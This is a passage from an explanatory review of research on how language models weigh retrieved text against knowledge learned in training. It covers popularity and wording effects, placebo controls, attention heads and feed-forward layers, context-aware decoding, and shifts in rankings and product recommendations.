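With the false sentence alone, popularity made almost no difference except for Llama. It may still have had some influence, since a model that follows a sentence 97% to 99% of the time leaves little room for a difference to show. The difference for Llama came partly from false sentences that were easy to spot, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

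Popularity may also have an effect partly because models are more likely to answer correctly about popular subjects, such as who directed a famous film. The regression didn't control for whether the model had been right without the document. After the "You said" reminder, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For the other four models, the gap was under five percentage points.

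In *DYNAMICQA*, the source of the dataset Augenstein describes, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that a fact's popularity matters less than how often it changes. They counted how often editors had revised each fact in Wikidata and tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. Llama-2 adopted the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for facts with no recorded revisions and in 61.0% for revised facts. The other two models showed gaps of 17 to 19 points.

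For Llama-2, the number of revisions correlated at −0.27 with a version of the persuasion score that groups sampled answers by meaning. The correlation with popularity was only about 0.10 in size, and that with the spread of the model's answers before it saw the passage was close to zero. None of these correlations is strong, and a regression combining several such measures explained about 14% of the variation.

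Jeripity Venkata ran a similar comparison on the PopQA questions and got the opposite result. Page views and revisions were essentially uncorrelated (−0.002), and only page views predicted resistance when both were in the same regression.

The kind of fact may explain the disagreement. A film's director doesn't change, so revisions to the film's entry mostly reflect how active the editors are. The studies also counted different edits. For a question about Rand Paul's father, Jeripity Venkata counted every edit to the senator's entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. Their prompts also showed the passage without any earlier reply from the model, unlike Jeripity Venkata's.

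Without a passage, their models also answered few questions correctly. Llama-2 got 13.1% of the unchanging facts right and 10.4% of the changing ones. So in most cases where a passage "persuaded" a model, the passage's answer did not replace a correct one.

The World Cup title can't distinguish the two accounts because it is very popular and also changes often, so both predict that a model will keep the answer "Argentina". A better test would compare famous facts that never change, such as the author of *Hamlet*, with obscure ones that change every year, such as the champions of a minor league, and count revisions to each fact separately.

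### Changing only the question

Fouilhé and colleagues varied the wording of the question in their test of 31 models. Their main prompts gave a false capital and then asked for the real one, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 218 countries with one another's capitals to make 47,299 prompts.

For the wording test, the researchers kept the false statement unchanged but replaced the question with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "The capital of Poland is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" or "Of course, the capital of Poland is". They used 2,000 prompts per wording.

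With the question-and-answer wording, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, never gave the capital it had learned in training. With "Of course", it gave that capital 95.0% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.1% to 95.2%. The paper's abstract reports a largest change of 80 points, but its body and appendix report 95.0. The 80-point figure probably comes from the part of the test that used only the Pythia models.

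Older models were less sensitive to wording. The largest difference between wordings was 7 to 16 points for the GPT-2 models, 23 for the smallest Pythia model and 90 for the largest. Part of the reason may be that a model with little knowledge has little to switch to. Wording may matter because a statement followed by "Q:" and "A:" resembles a reading test, where the text is supposed to supply the answer, while "Of course" introduces something everybody knows.

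A swing this large makes it hard to tell from one wording whether a model generally favors retrieved text or its own memory. The same study found that post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered reliance on memory by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. Since changing the wording shifted results for some of these models by more than 80 points, post-training may have changed how they interpret this style of prompt more than how they weigh sources.

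Wording can also hide an effect. In 17 of the 31 models, reliance on memory rose clearly with how often the country's name appears in ordinary text, much as in the popularity results above. It didn't rise in Qwen3-14B. Under the question-and-answer wording, that model relied on memory at most 2.4% of the time in any group of countries, so the rate could hardly differ between groups. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's untuned version relied on memory 21% to 32% of the time and showed no rise either.

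Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text without the formatting that chat assistants normally receive, and limited written answers to ten tokens. This kept the comparison between models even, but the swings might be smaller in a finished assistant, and nobody has tested the same wordings on one.

### Text that has nothing to do with the question

A snippet adds length to a prompt as well as information, and length alone can change the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised the share of answers following the false statement from 29% to 93%. It lowered the share by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model.

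When the researchers replaced the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting it, all 31 models followed it more often. The median increase was 19 points. In the Pythia models, the unrelated prose about plant cells had a comparable effect, so their increase may not be a response to better evidence. The plant-cell prose often had no comparable effect in the other families, so the content of the supporting passage is the more likely cause for those models.

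The position of the filler also matters. Moving the plant-cell prose ahead of the false statement, so that the statement came directly before the question, cut the 2.8-billion-parameter model's rate from 93% to 41%. If models simply favoured the most recent text, the rate should have risen.

Unrelated text can also stop a model from giving a correct answer that it gives without the text. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) first tested six models and discarded the questions each one got wrong. They then asked the remaining questions again with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. The documents covered similar subjects, so a question about one person's occupation came with text about other people's occupations. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option.

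On questions of general fact, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time, although it had just answered the same questions correctly and the prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well. Qwen2-7B did so 80.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, did so 6.1% of the time.

The models still had the knowledge. Instructing them to write down their knowledge before answering reduced the share of "unknown" answers to between 0.5% and 4.8%. They had apparently treated the documents as the only permitted source. o1 was already less prone to this, and current assistants may be too.

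Cheng and colleagues report that context suppressed the trained answer in over 60% of cases for scientific knowledge. Models held on to common-sense knowledge much better, and GPT and Llama models reached up to 80% accuracy on it with irrelevant documents and the ordinary instruction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites the 60% figure as applying to context of any kind, across six models and three types of knowledge.

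In a paired probe, a change from "Argentina" to "unknown" counts as a flip, so the flip rate could be high even if every snippet were irrelevant to the question. The context preference rate is safer, because "unknown" doesn't match the snippet, but it can still mislead when a small model copies words from the prompt regardless of their meaning. Fouilhé and colleagues tested for this by changing the false statement to "The capital of Poland is not London." The largest Pythia model's rate of favouring "London" fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest favoured it 96% of the time before the change and 97% after it, so its high rate doesn't show that it deferred to what the statement said.

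### Models with no answer to give up

When Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement, the small models that had seemed to defer to it on questions about book authors (GPT-2, and Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters) didn't name a single author correctly. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of questions correctly without the statement, so there it did contradict something the models already believed.

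Whether a model appears to know a fact already depends partly on how the experimenter checks. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one, even the smallest models favoured the right answer at least half the time for every type of fact. The researchers take this as a sign of some stored knowledge, but guessing would also give 50%, so it is weak evidence for models that score near 50%. A model can also slightly favour the right answer and still never write it. For a probe that scores written answers, it is better to check whether the model consistently writes the same answer without retrieved text.

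That answer doesn't have to be right, although Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right. If the experimenter requires only that the answer be consistent, the probe can measure helpful and harmful deference separately.

### Noise and placebo runs

Jeripity Venkata asked each question once per condition at temperature zero, so the study doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway. That rate can be estimated from a condition in which Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer and replaced the advice with "xx". The second prompt contained no new information, so any switch came from random sampling or the slightly different wording. Their averages imply that Gemma switched about 12% of the time in that condition.

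The size of the correction for random switching depends on the score. Random switching adds directly to the flip rate. It adds less to the context preference rate, because a random switch only sometimes produces the snippet's answer. The baseline for that score is how often the model gives the snippet's answer without seeing the snippet.

Controlling for the effects of added text takes a placebo, a passage of the same length with no information about the answer. Repeating the ungrounded run isn't enough. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), each question has seven possible documents with exactly the same number of tokens. For the question about the capital of France, a placebo document reads "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

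Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, needed such a comparison to train a model to write better search queries. They rewarded each search according to how much its results raised the probability of the right answer:

gain = ln p(right answer | retrieved documents) − average of ln p(right answer | random documents)

Each probability is an average over the answer's tokens, and the random documents came from searches for other questions. Liang and colleagues chose random documents over an empty prompt because an empty prompt also differs from real documents in length and layout, and the reward would have reflected those differences as well as the difference in content.

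They also trained models with other baselines and compared the average share of questions each model got exactly right on seven test sets. Using random documents as the baseline gave 43.0%. Using the lowest-ranked results for the same query gave a lower score, 41.4%, probably because those results were still related to the question. Using an empty prompt gave 40.3%, the same as training without the reward, so that baseline was evidently of little use. This evidence is indirect because it measures how well the trained models answered, not how biased each baseline was.

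The measure is misleading when the model already knows the answer. One model, asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed, gave "1889" a log-probability of −0.18 with random documents and −0.42 with a relevant one. The gain was −0.24 even though the relevant document was correct, because that document also mentioned 1887, which took some probability away from 1889. Liang and colleagues therefore ignored gains and losses smaller than 0.5.

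A placebo can change what a persuasion score seems to show. In the World Cup example, the page confirming Argentina as champions scored 0.09 nats against a prompt with no snippet. Suppose that an equally long report on a basketball final moves the model from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 (for Argentina, Spain and anything else) to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, because it now sometimes says that it can't tell. That report scores 0.16 nats:

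0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.10)
= −0.173 + 0 + 0.330 ≈ 0.16 nats

A score of 0.09 for the page about Argentina is then no evidence that its content had any effect.

Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, asked small models 150 multiple-choice questions on the law of Bangladesh and counted an answer as right only if the model chose it in all four orders of the options. Supplying five sections of an act, including the one that settled the question, raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's score from 38.7% to 57.3%. As a placebo, the researchers replaced the decisive section with another from the same act, and the model still scored 49.3%. Over half of the apparent benefit, 10.6 of 18.6 points, therefore did not depend on the section that held the answer.

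For Gemma-4-E2B, the same swap removed the whole gain. The model scored 70.0% with no law, 84.7% with the decisive section and 69.3% with the replacement sections. The size of the placebo effect therefore has to be measured separately for each model. Because the replacement sections came from the same act, they may have contained useful hints, so some of the 10.6 points could reflect sensible use of related law.

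### Choosing the placebo

Placebos of the same length can have opposite effects. With the false statement directly before the question, the largest Pythia model followed it 51% of the time. Adding 128 tokens about plant cells before the question raised this to 62%, while adding the same amount of text giving the true capitals of other countries lowered it to 31%. Text on a neighbouring subject is the more realistic placebo, because retrieved text is usually related to the question, but text on a distant subject better isolates the effect of length. Running both takes little extra work and shows whether the result depends on the choice of placebo.

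Models can also take answers from a placebo. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models that read several proposed solutions to a problem before answering did worse than models that solved it afresh. Replacing the proposals with similarly long solutions to unrelated problems reproduced much of the loss. Of the 192 wrong answers in those placebo runs, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. A placebo about last year's ice hockey champions might lead a model to name them, so the scorer should look for the placebo's answers as well as the snippet's.

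Sometimes the prompt causes a model's errors. An earlier study reported that adding random documents to the prompt could make models more accurate. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *The Powerless Noise* using that study's prompt. Llama-3 answered 14.6% of questions correctly when given only the document containing the answer, and 68.7% when twelve random documents were added.

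The replies showed that placeholder text was the cause. The prompt told Llama-3 to answer in at most five tokens, and 73.6% of its replies contained text such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". The random documents happened to make this less common. After the researchers used the model's chat format, reworded the instruction and allowed longer replies, Llama-3 scored 87.0% with no random documents and 85.4% with twelve.

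Scoring rules can cause similar errors. Mahadi and colleagues found that additional training raised a model's score on one set of bar exam questions by 50 points when the scorer accepted only replies in an exact format. The gain was 3 points when they instead compared the model's probabilities for the four options, which suggests that the model had mostly learned the format.

### A probe with the controls in place

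Suppose an experimenter has 200 questions to which the model gives a dependable answer without retrieval, each with a snippet that contradicts that answer. The results might look like this:

| Run | Keeps its answer | Gives the snippet's answer | Gives neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text, repeated | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Unrelated text of equal length | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Snippet | 30% | 62% | 8% |

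The flip rate is 70% with the snippet, 20% with unrelated text and 6% with no text. The snippet's answer appears in 62% of replies with the snippet and 2% with unrelated text, so about 60 points of deference are due to what the snippet says. Subtracting the flip rate for unrelated text from the flip rate for the snippet would give only 50 points, because the snippet also reduced the share of replies that gave neither the original answer nor the snippet's.

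These figures would still hold for only one wording. The experimenter should repeat every run with several wordings, including a plain question, one that real users are likely to type and an instruction to use both sources. The ungrounded and placebo runs must include the same instruction. If one wording gives 60 points of deference and another gives 15, the range is more informative than the average.

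Testing 200 questions with four wordings, two kinds of placebo and five repeats of every run takes 16,000 calls. Jeripity Venkata paid about $95 for 8,970 short calls, so 16,000 would cost around $170 at similar prices, and more if the snippets were full-length web pages.

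## Inside the network: where the two sources compete

Comparing a model's answers in a paired probe doesn't show how the model reached them. If the model's weights are public, researchers can also measure the steps between the prompt and the answer. They can test whether one part of the network helps produce the answer by switching that part off and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Heads, feed-forward layers and the logit lens

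A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in every list. After the final layer, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two main kinds of parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a head at the end of the prompt might copy "Spain" from a snippet. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. A feed-forward layer might raise the score of "Argentina" whenever the list of numbers at that position represents football's world champions. The two roles overlap, because heads can also fetch a stored fact that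 earlier layers have attached to a name.

The logit lens reads a provisional answer from a middle layer. The researcher takes that layer's list at the last position and applies the conversion the model normally applies only after the final layer. Doing this at every layer shows whether "Spain" overtakes "Argentina" and, if so, at which layer.

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave a Pythia model prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", which Fouilhé and colleagues later reused in their test of 31 models. The Pythia model had 1.4 billion parameters and 384 attention heads. Yu and colleagues measured how much each head's output raised the score of "Warsaw" relative to "London". Some heads consistently favoured the answer learned in training (memory heads), and others consistently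 favoured the answer in the prompt (context heads).

Multiplying the output of a single memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that matched the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share of trained answers from 43% to 4%. Amplifying the same head to get the opposite effect raised the share of trained answers only to 50%. Because a factor of −0.7 reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, the result shows that the head can control the answer but doesn't show how much it normally contributes.

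The tokens this head promoted most strongly were mostly geographical. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave both the trained answer and the prompt's answer less often, and more of its replies were invalid. The head therefore seems to handle knowledge about places rather than act as a general switch between memory and prompt.

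Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how information moves through the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. They told the model that the capital of France is Rome, asked for the capital, and then either zeroed the output of some layers or blocked attention between particular tokens. Early feed-forward layers mattered a lot, apparently because they attach stored information to names. Attention then carried the question to the last position, and attention heads in the second half of the network fetched either "Paris" or "Rome".

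When the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made that answer more likely, but blocking attention to "France" in the false sentence made it less likely. The false sentence was therefore also helping the model recall the fact it contradicted.

When the prompt contained both a true and a false sentence about the capital, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. But it now copied the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it from its weights. A test of the model's outputs would show only that it had kept its original answer.

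Jin and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads. Removing those that worked against the trained answer raised that answer's average share across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing those that worked against the prompt's answer raised the prompt answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads chosen using questions about capital cities also affected answers about languages, countries and continents. The effect looks more general than that of the single head in Pythia, but these questions are all about geography too. On questions from Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, the average gain in correct answers was smaller, at 6.2%. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether removing the heads damaged the models' other abilities.

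### Heads that switch roles

A head's role also depends on how the prompt presents the false claim. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2b a false capital either in one sentence or in a fluent paragraph. They picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version. For two of the four, removal had the opposite effect in the paragraph version:

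| Head (layer, number) | Effect of removal, one sentence | Effect of removal, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* uses the labels "memory head" and "context head" for a head's dominant function, not its only one. The table suggests that even the dominant function can change with the prompt. Each head receives the output of earlier layers, and adding a paragraph of supporting detail to the prompt changes that output.

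Interventions can also cancel each other out. With the paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues got better control by using only heads that helped in every version of the conflict. They ran the model once to record those heads' outputs, then added scaled copies of them in a second run.

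### Statements that the retrieved text doesn't support

Assistants write paragraphs, which are much longer than the one or two tokens needed to name a capital city. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied longer replies by Llama2-7B to prompts with accurate retrieved text. Human annotators had marked which replies contradicted the text or went beyond it.

One study scored the two sources separately. For the retrieved text, it took the 10% of tokens that an attention head attended to most and measured how similar their final representations were to that of the token being written. For memory, it applied the logit lens before and after a feed-forward layer and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the layer changed the provisional answer.

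The context score was higher in supported replies for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. The heads most closely tied to unsupported replies tended to be copying heads, which pass information from one token to another unchanged, though the correlations were moderate (0.41 and 0.46). These heads usually attended to the relevant text, but the model lost the information afterwards. Late feed-forward layers also changed the provisional answer more in unsupported replies than in supported ones. To test causation, Sun, Zang and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the late feed-forward layers. Both changes affected the probability of the supported replies more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

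*CoRect* (2026) gives a similar account of conflicts, in which early layers reflect the retrieved evidence and certain deep feed-forward layers overwrite it with the trained answer. This account doesn't fit easily with Jin and colleagues' finding that removing late feed-forward layers from GPT-2 XL had little or no effect, though the studies used different models, tasks and interventions. The *ReDeEP* check amplified layers, which can do damage even if their normal contribution is harmless, so it is weaker evidence about how the layers normally behave than a removal test would be.

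The *ReDeEP* scores may also not measure what their names suggest. *LUMINA* (2025) points out that although they correlate with unsupported replies, nobody had validated them as measures of how much a model uses its context or its memory. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested the detector on text written by other models and concluded that the memory score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama was less informative there.

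### When the two answers separate

Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to their 31 models, using 500 capital-city prompts per condition. At each layer, they subtracted the log-probability of the true capital from that of the false one. In every model family, the gap became decisive only in the second half of the network. This agrees with Jin and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 XL fetched its answer mainly in layers 24 to 48.

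But the lens shows when a preference becomes readable, and the model may form it earlier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that early layers often store information in a form that the final conversion step can't read, so the lens returns gibberish. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer and often reveals factual information much earlier. Nobody has repeated the 31-model comparison with a tuned lens. *CoRect*'s finding about early layers also relies on the ordinary lens. *FACTUM* (2026) makes the same objection to *ReDeEP*'s memory score.

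### A paired probe at every token

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, turned the comparison between grounded and ungrounded answers into a way of writing the answer. In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a Llama model still says that the country has won it twice. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the document before each token and combines the logits:

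score = (1 + a) · logit with context − a · logit without context

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and when a is zero the model writes as usual. Both runs include the part of the answer written so far, so each token gets its own comparison between the two.

Suppose a snippet about Spain's win has moved the model only part of the way, and a is 1. In terms of probabilities, the formula squares each grounded probability, divides it by the ungrounded one, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

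| Answer | Without snippet | With snippet | Squared and divided | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 26.5% |
| Spain | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.225 | 72.1% |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.5% |

The most likely answer changes from Argentina to Spain. In terms of Bayes' rule, the snippet multiplied the odds of Spain against Argentina by about 4.7, from 0.125 to 0.58, and the formula multiplies them by about 4.7 again, to 2.7. The formula counts the same evidence twice, which helps if the model gave a reliable snippet too little weight.

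The division can also promote an unsuitable token. If a token has a probability of 1% with the snippet and 0.01% without it, squaring the first and dividing by the second gives a score of 1.0, almost as high as the score for "Spain". *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that decoders of this kind need a limit on which tokens they consider.

On Natural Questions passages with swapped names, context-aware decoding raised the share of Llama-30B's replies that exactly matched the substituted answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. The model's score on the unaltered passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. FLAN-T5, which was already trained to follow instructions, gained much less. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on swapped passages and fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training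 data, which included Natural Questions.

### The same boost for a false snippet

The formula works the same way whether or not the snippet is true. Suppose a newer model gives Spain a probability of 0.80 and Argentina 0.10 without retrieval, and an outdated page changes these to 0.60 and 0.35. The arithmetic is the same with the names exchanged, so the model answers "Argentina" with a probability of 72%.

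*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models, after first checking which facts each model had learned. When a model had learned the answer but the context was false, ordinary decoding gave the right answer only 1% to 5.25% of the time, and context-aware decoding at a = 1 did so less than 1% of the time. When a false context named Lyon as the capital of France, all four models answered "Lyon" even under ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding therefore had few right answers to overturn, and it could overturn more in models that follow false text less often.

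It also lowered scores when the model and the context agreed, with Llama3-8B's exact-match score falling from 64.75% to 21.25%. Many of the errors were in how the models wrote the answer, not in what they believed. Llama3 copied whole sentences after giving the right name, and Qwen2.5-7B stopped early, writing "Alexander" for "Alexander Fleming".

### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

At each token, Jiang and colleagues' alternative compares the highest probability in the grounded run with the highest in the ungrounded run. If the grounded run's is higher, the method amplifies the context's influence on the answer. Otherwise, it moves the answer back towards memory. The adjustment grows with the divergence between the two runs.

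This raised the share of right answers given false context to between 15.75% and 33.25%. When only the context was right, three of the models scored just 2 to 4 points below ordinary decoding, and Llama3-8B improved. But on Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 60.35% to 48.38%. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to which source is right. In the World Cup table, the highest probability is 0.60 in the grounded run and 0.80 in the ungrounded run, so Jiang and colleagues' rule would favor memory and leave Argentina at about 62%.

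Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, train a small classifier to predict from the model's attention whether the context conflicts with the model's memory. If it predicts no conflict, the model writes normally, which protects ordinary answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fixed-strength decoding cut Llama2-7B's accuracy from 81.4% to 58.5%, while their method scored 83.9%. When the classifier predicts a conflict, the method always favours the context, so it offers no defence against a false snippet.

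A paired probe usually changes both the passage and the instruction to use it, so *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, November 2026) presents a method that treats them separately. The paper first measured the two effects in six models by replacing either the passage with one from another question or the instruction with its opposite. Changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's reply 22 times as much as changing the instruction did (the median across models). When the passage contradicted the model's memory, reversing the instruction still shifted the log-odds between the two answers by 1.4 to 8.4 nats, changing the odds by a factor of at least four.

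Lee and colleagues' decoder gives the instruction a strength of 1.0 and the passage 0.5. It scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary sampling on passages that contradict known facts and 0.8 points higher on ordinary passages. Context-aware decoding scored 7.8 points higher than ordinary sampling on the contradicting passages but 2.1 points lower on the ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it also got 7.1% of the questions wrong that ordinary sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7% for Lee and colleagues' decoder. For the contradicting passages, Lee and colleagues count the passage's false answer as correct, so a higher score there means that the model gave the passage's answer more often.

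Other methods adjust the network instead of its output. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that finding where a model stores a fact doesn't show where to intervene. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, rewarded for faithful replies, that strengthens or weakens each feed-forward layer at every token. *SPARK* beat competing methods by up to 3.49% on standard retrieval tasks.

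### Which models researchers can open

All these experiments need access to a model's internals, or at least to its logits, so they use open models. Most of the models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the largest have 32 billion. Apart from the *ReDeEP* work, the evidence comes mainly from short factual questions, often with a single false sentence in the prompt. No one has shown that the same heads or layers matter when a model reads twenty search results and reasons at length before answering.

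Outside researchers can test how commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 behave, but they can't look for the attention heads responsible for that behaviour. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* also tested Llama 4 Maverick, which has public weights. Researchers could in principle trace the causes of its behaviour, though it is much larger than any model whose internals these studies have analysed.

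## Rankings and recommendations with no single right answer

"What are the best SUVs?" has no single right answer, unlike "Who are the world champions?" A model answers the SUV question with a list, and two runs can produce different lists without either being wrong. An experimenter can still compare answers with and without retrieved text, but can't sort them by whether they match the model's answer without retrieval, the retrieved text's answer, or neither.

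In an invented example, a model is asked to rank the five best makers of family SUVs. Without retrieved text, it lists Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Subaru and Kia. With retrieved snippets, it lists Honda, Toyota, Hyundai, Kia and Mazda. Four makers appear in both lists and six appear in at least one, so the overlap (the Jaccard index) is 4/6, or 67%. The four shared makers moved by 1.25 places on average. Counting Subaru as having fallen to sixth raises the average to 1.4, so the scorer needs a rule for items that drop out.

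If no snippet mentions Mazda, its entry in the grounded list of five has no support in the retrieved text. Repeating both runs also gives each maker a mention rate, the share of answers that name it. Subaru's rate might fall from 60% without the snippets to 15% with them.

### Shuffled snippets and swapped names

In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested how much GPT-4o's rankings depend on retrieved text. They compared questions about popular entities, such as the best SUVs, with questions about niche ones, such as the top family law firms in Toronto. For each question, a version of GPT-4o with web search returned excerpts from web pages. GPT-4o without a search tool then received the question and the excerpts and produced a baseline ranking.

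The researchers then had GPT-4o rank the entities again under altered conditions, with ten runs of each. In one condition they shuffled the excerpts. In another they picked two entities at random and exchanged their names throughout the excerpts, so that praise for one became praise for the other. They also repeated the shuffle with an instruction to use only the excerpts and no prior knowledge. The score was the average number of places that an entity moved from its baseline rank:

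| Entities | Excerpts shuffled | Excerpts shuffled, excerpts-only instruction | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 2.30 | 1.52 | 2.60 |
| Niche | 4.15 | 0.46 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o uses retrieved text mostly to confirm what it already believes about popular entities, but that the text determines how it ranks niche ones.

They also had GPT-4o compare the entities two at a time, ranked them by number of wins, and checked this ranking against the one GPT-4o gave in a single answer. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.911 for popular entities and 0.556 for niche ones. Telling GPT-4o to use only the excerpts raised these values to 1.000 and 0.689. A ten-item list contains 45 pairs, and all four values are multiples of 1/45, so they may come from a single question per group. Both rankings drew on the same excerpts,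 so close agreement could reflect clear excerpts as easily as firm prior beliefs.

### Instability or deference

Swapping names moved popular entities only 13% further than shuffling did, and niche entities 12% further. Shuffling doesn't change the excerpts' content, so most of the movement after a swap could be instability that any change to the prompt would cause. The niche rankings were much less stable, but that doesn't show GPT-4o deferred more to the text about law firms than to the text about SUVs.

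The size of the shifts also suggests instability. A model that followed the excerpts perfectly would exchange the two swapped entities and leave the others in place. In a ten-item list, two random entities are 3.67 places apart on average, so the mean shift across all ten would be 2 × 3.67 / 10, or 0.73 places, and slightly less for longer lists. The measured shifts of 2.60 and 4.63 are several times larger, so entities that weren't swapped must have moved too. Checking only whether the two swapped entities took each other's places would test deference more directly.

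Even the popular rankings were not very stable. Randomly reordering a list of n items moves each item by (n² − 1) / 3n places on average, which is 3.3 places for ten items. The popular rankings shifted by 2.30, or 70% of that. The niche rankings shifted by 4.15, more than random reordering would produce, which is hard to explain unless the niche lists were longer or the scoring heavily penalised entities that dropped out.

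Telling GPT-4o to use only the excerpts reduced the effect of shuffling on its niche rankings by 89%. This is also puzzling, because the instruction should have changed little if GPT-4o was already building those rankings from the excerpts. GPT-4o may have been mixing in vague knowledge of law firms, which the instruction suppressed. It may also have returned shorter lists, in which entities can move fewer places.

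The stronger evidence of prior knowledge comes from the entities that GPT-4o added. In hundreds of queries about popular entities, an average of 16% of the ranked entities appeared in none of the excerpts. For SUVs, the rate was 3% for Honda, 6% for Toyota, 26% for Chevrolet, 58% for Cadillac and 73% for Infiniti. GPT-4o had no search tool at that stage, so it must have taken these names from its weights, except where an excerpt named a car model, such as the Escalade, without its maker. The most famous makers had the lowest rates, presumably because excerpts about SUVs nearly always mention them. GPT-4o may have remembered Toyota just as well as Infiniti, but this rate can't detect memory of a maker that the excerpts already mention.

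The experiment had no run without excerpts, so the researchers could not check whether the popular rankings stayed close to GPT-4o's ungrounded list, as their conclusion implies.

### Recommendations with no documents

*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) included such a run in a study of wireless earphones. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each picked two products, first from memory and then with 40 Korean documents in the prompt, four of them about the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3. Neither model recommended the Edifier earphones from memory in 100 trials. With the documents, GPT-4o-mini recommended them in 17% of trials and Claude Haiku in 14%. Almost all of those recommendations must therefore depend on the documents, since a product that never appears in 100 trials has a true rate of at most about 4%.

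The documents also changed how often the models recommended famous brands. Claude Haiku filled two places in each trial, and from memory it picked Samsung's earphones in 75% of trials, Sony's in 67% and Apple's in 58%. With the documents, Apple rose to 90%, Samsung fell to 69% and Sony fell to at most 27%. Eight of the documents were about Apple, seven about Samsung and three about Sony.

The ungrounded figures may describe brands better than particular products. GPT-4o-mini supposedly recommended the AirPods Pro 3 in every trial without documents, but its training data ends in 2023 and Apple released those earbuds in 2025. Either the scoring counted earlier AirPods or the prompt named the products.

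A brand can also have a mention rate of zero even though the model learned about it in training. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that models left out the tool brand Craftsman and the clothing retailer L.L.Bean when asked only about a product category, but readily named them when the prompt described what sets each brand apart. A snippet could work the same way, by cueing the model to name a brand it learned about in training.

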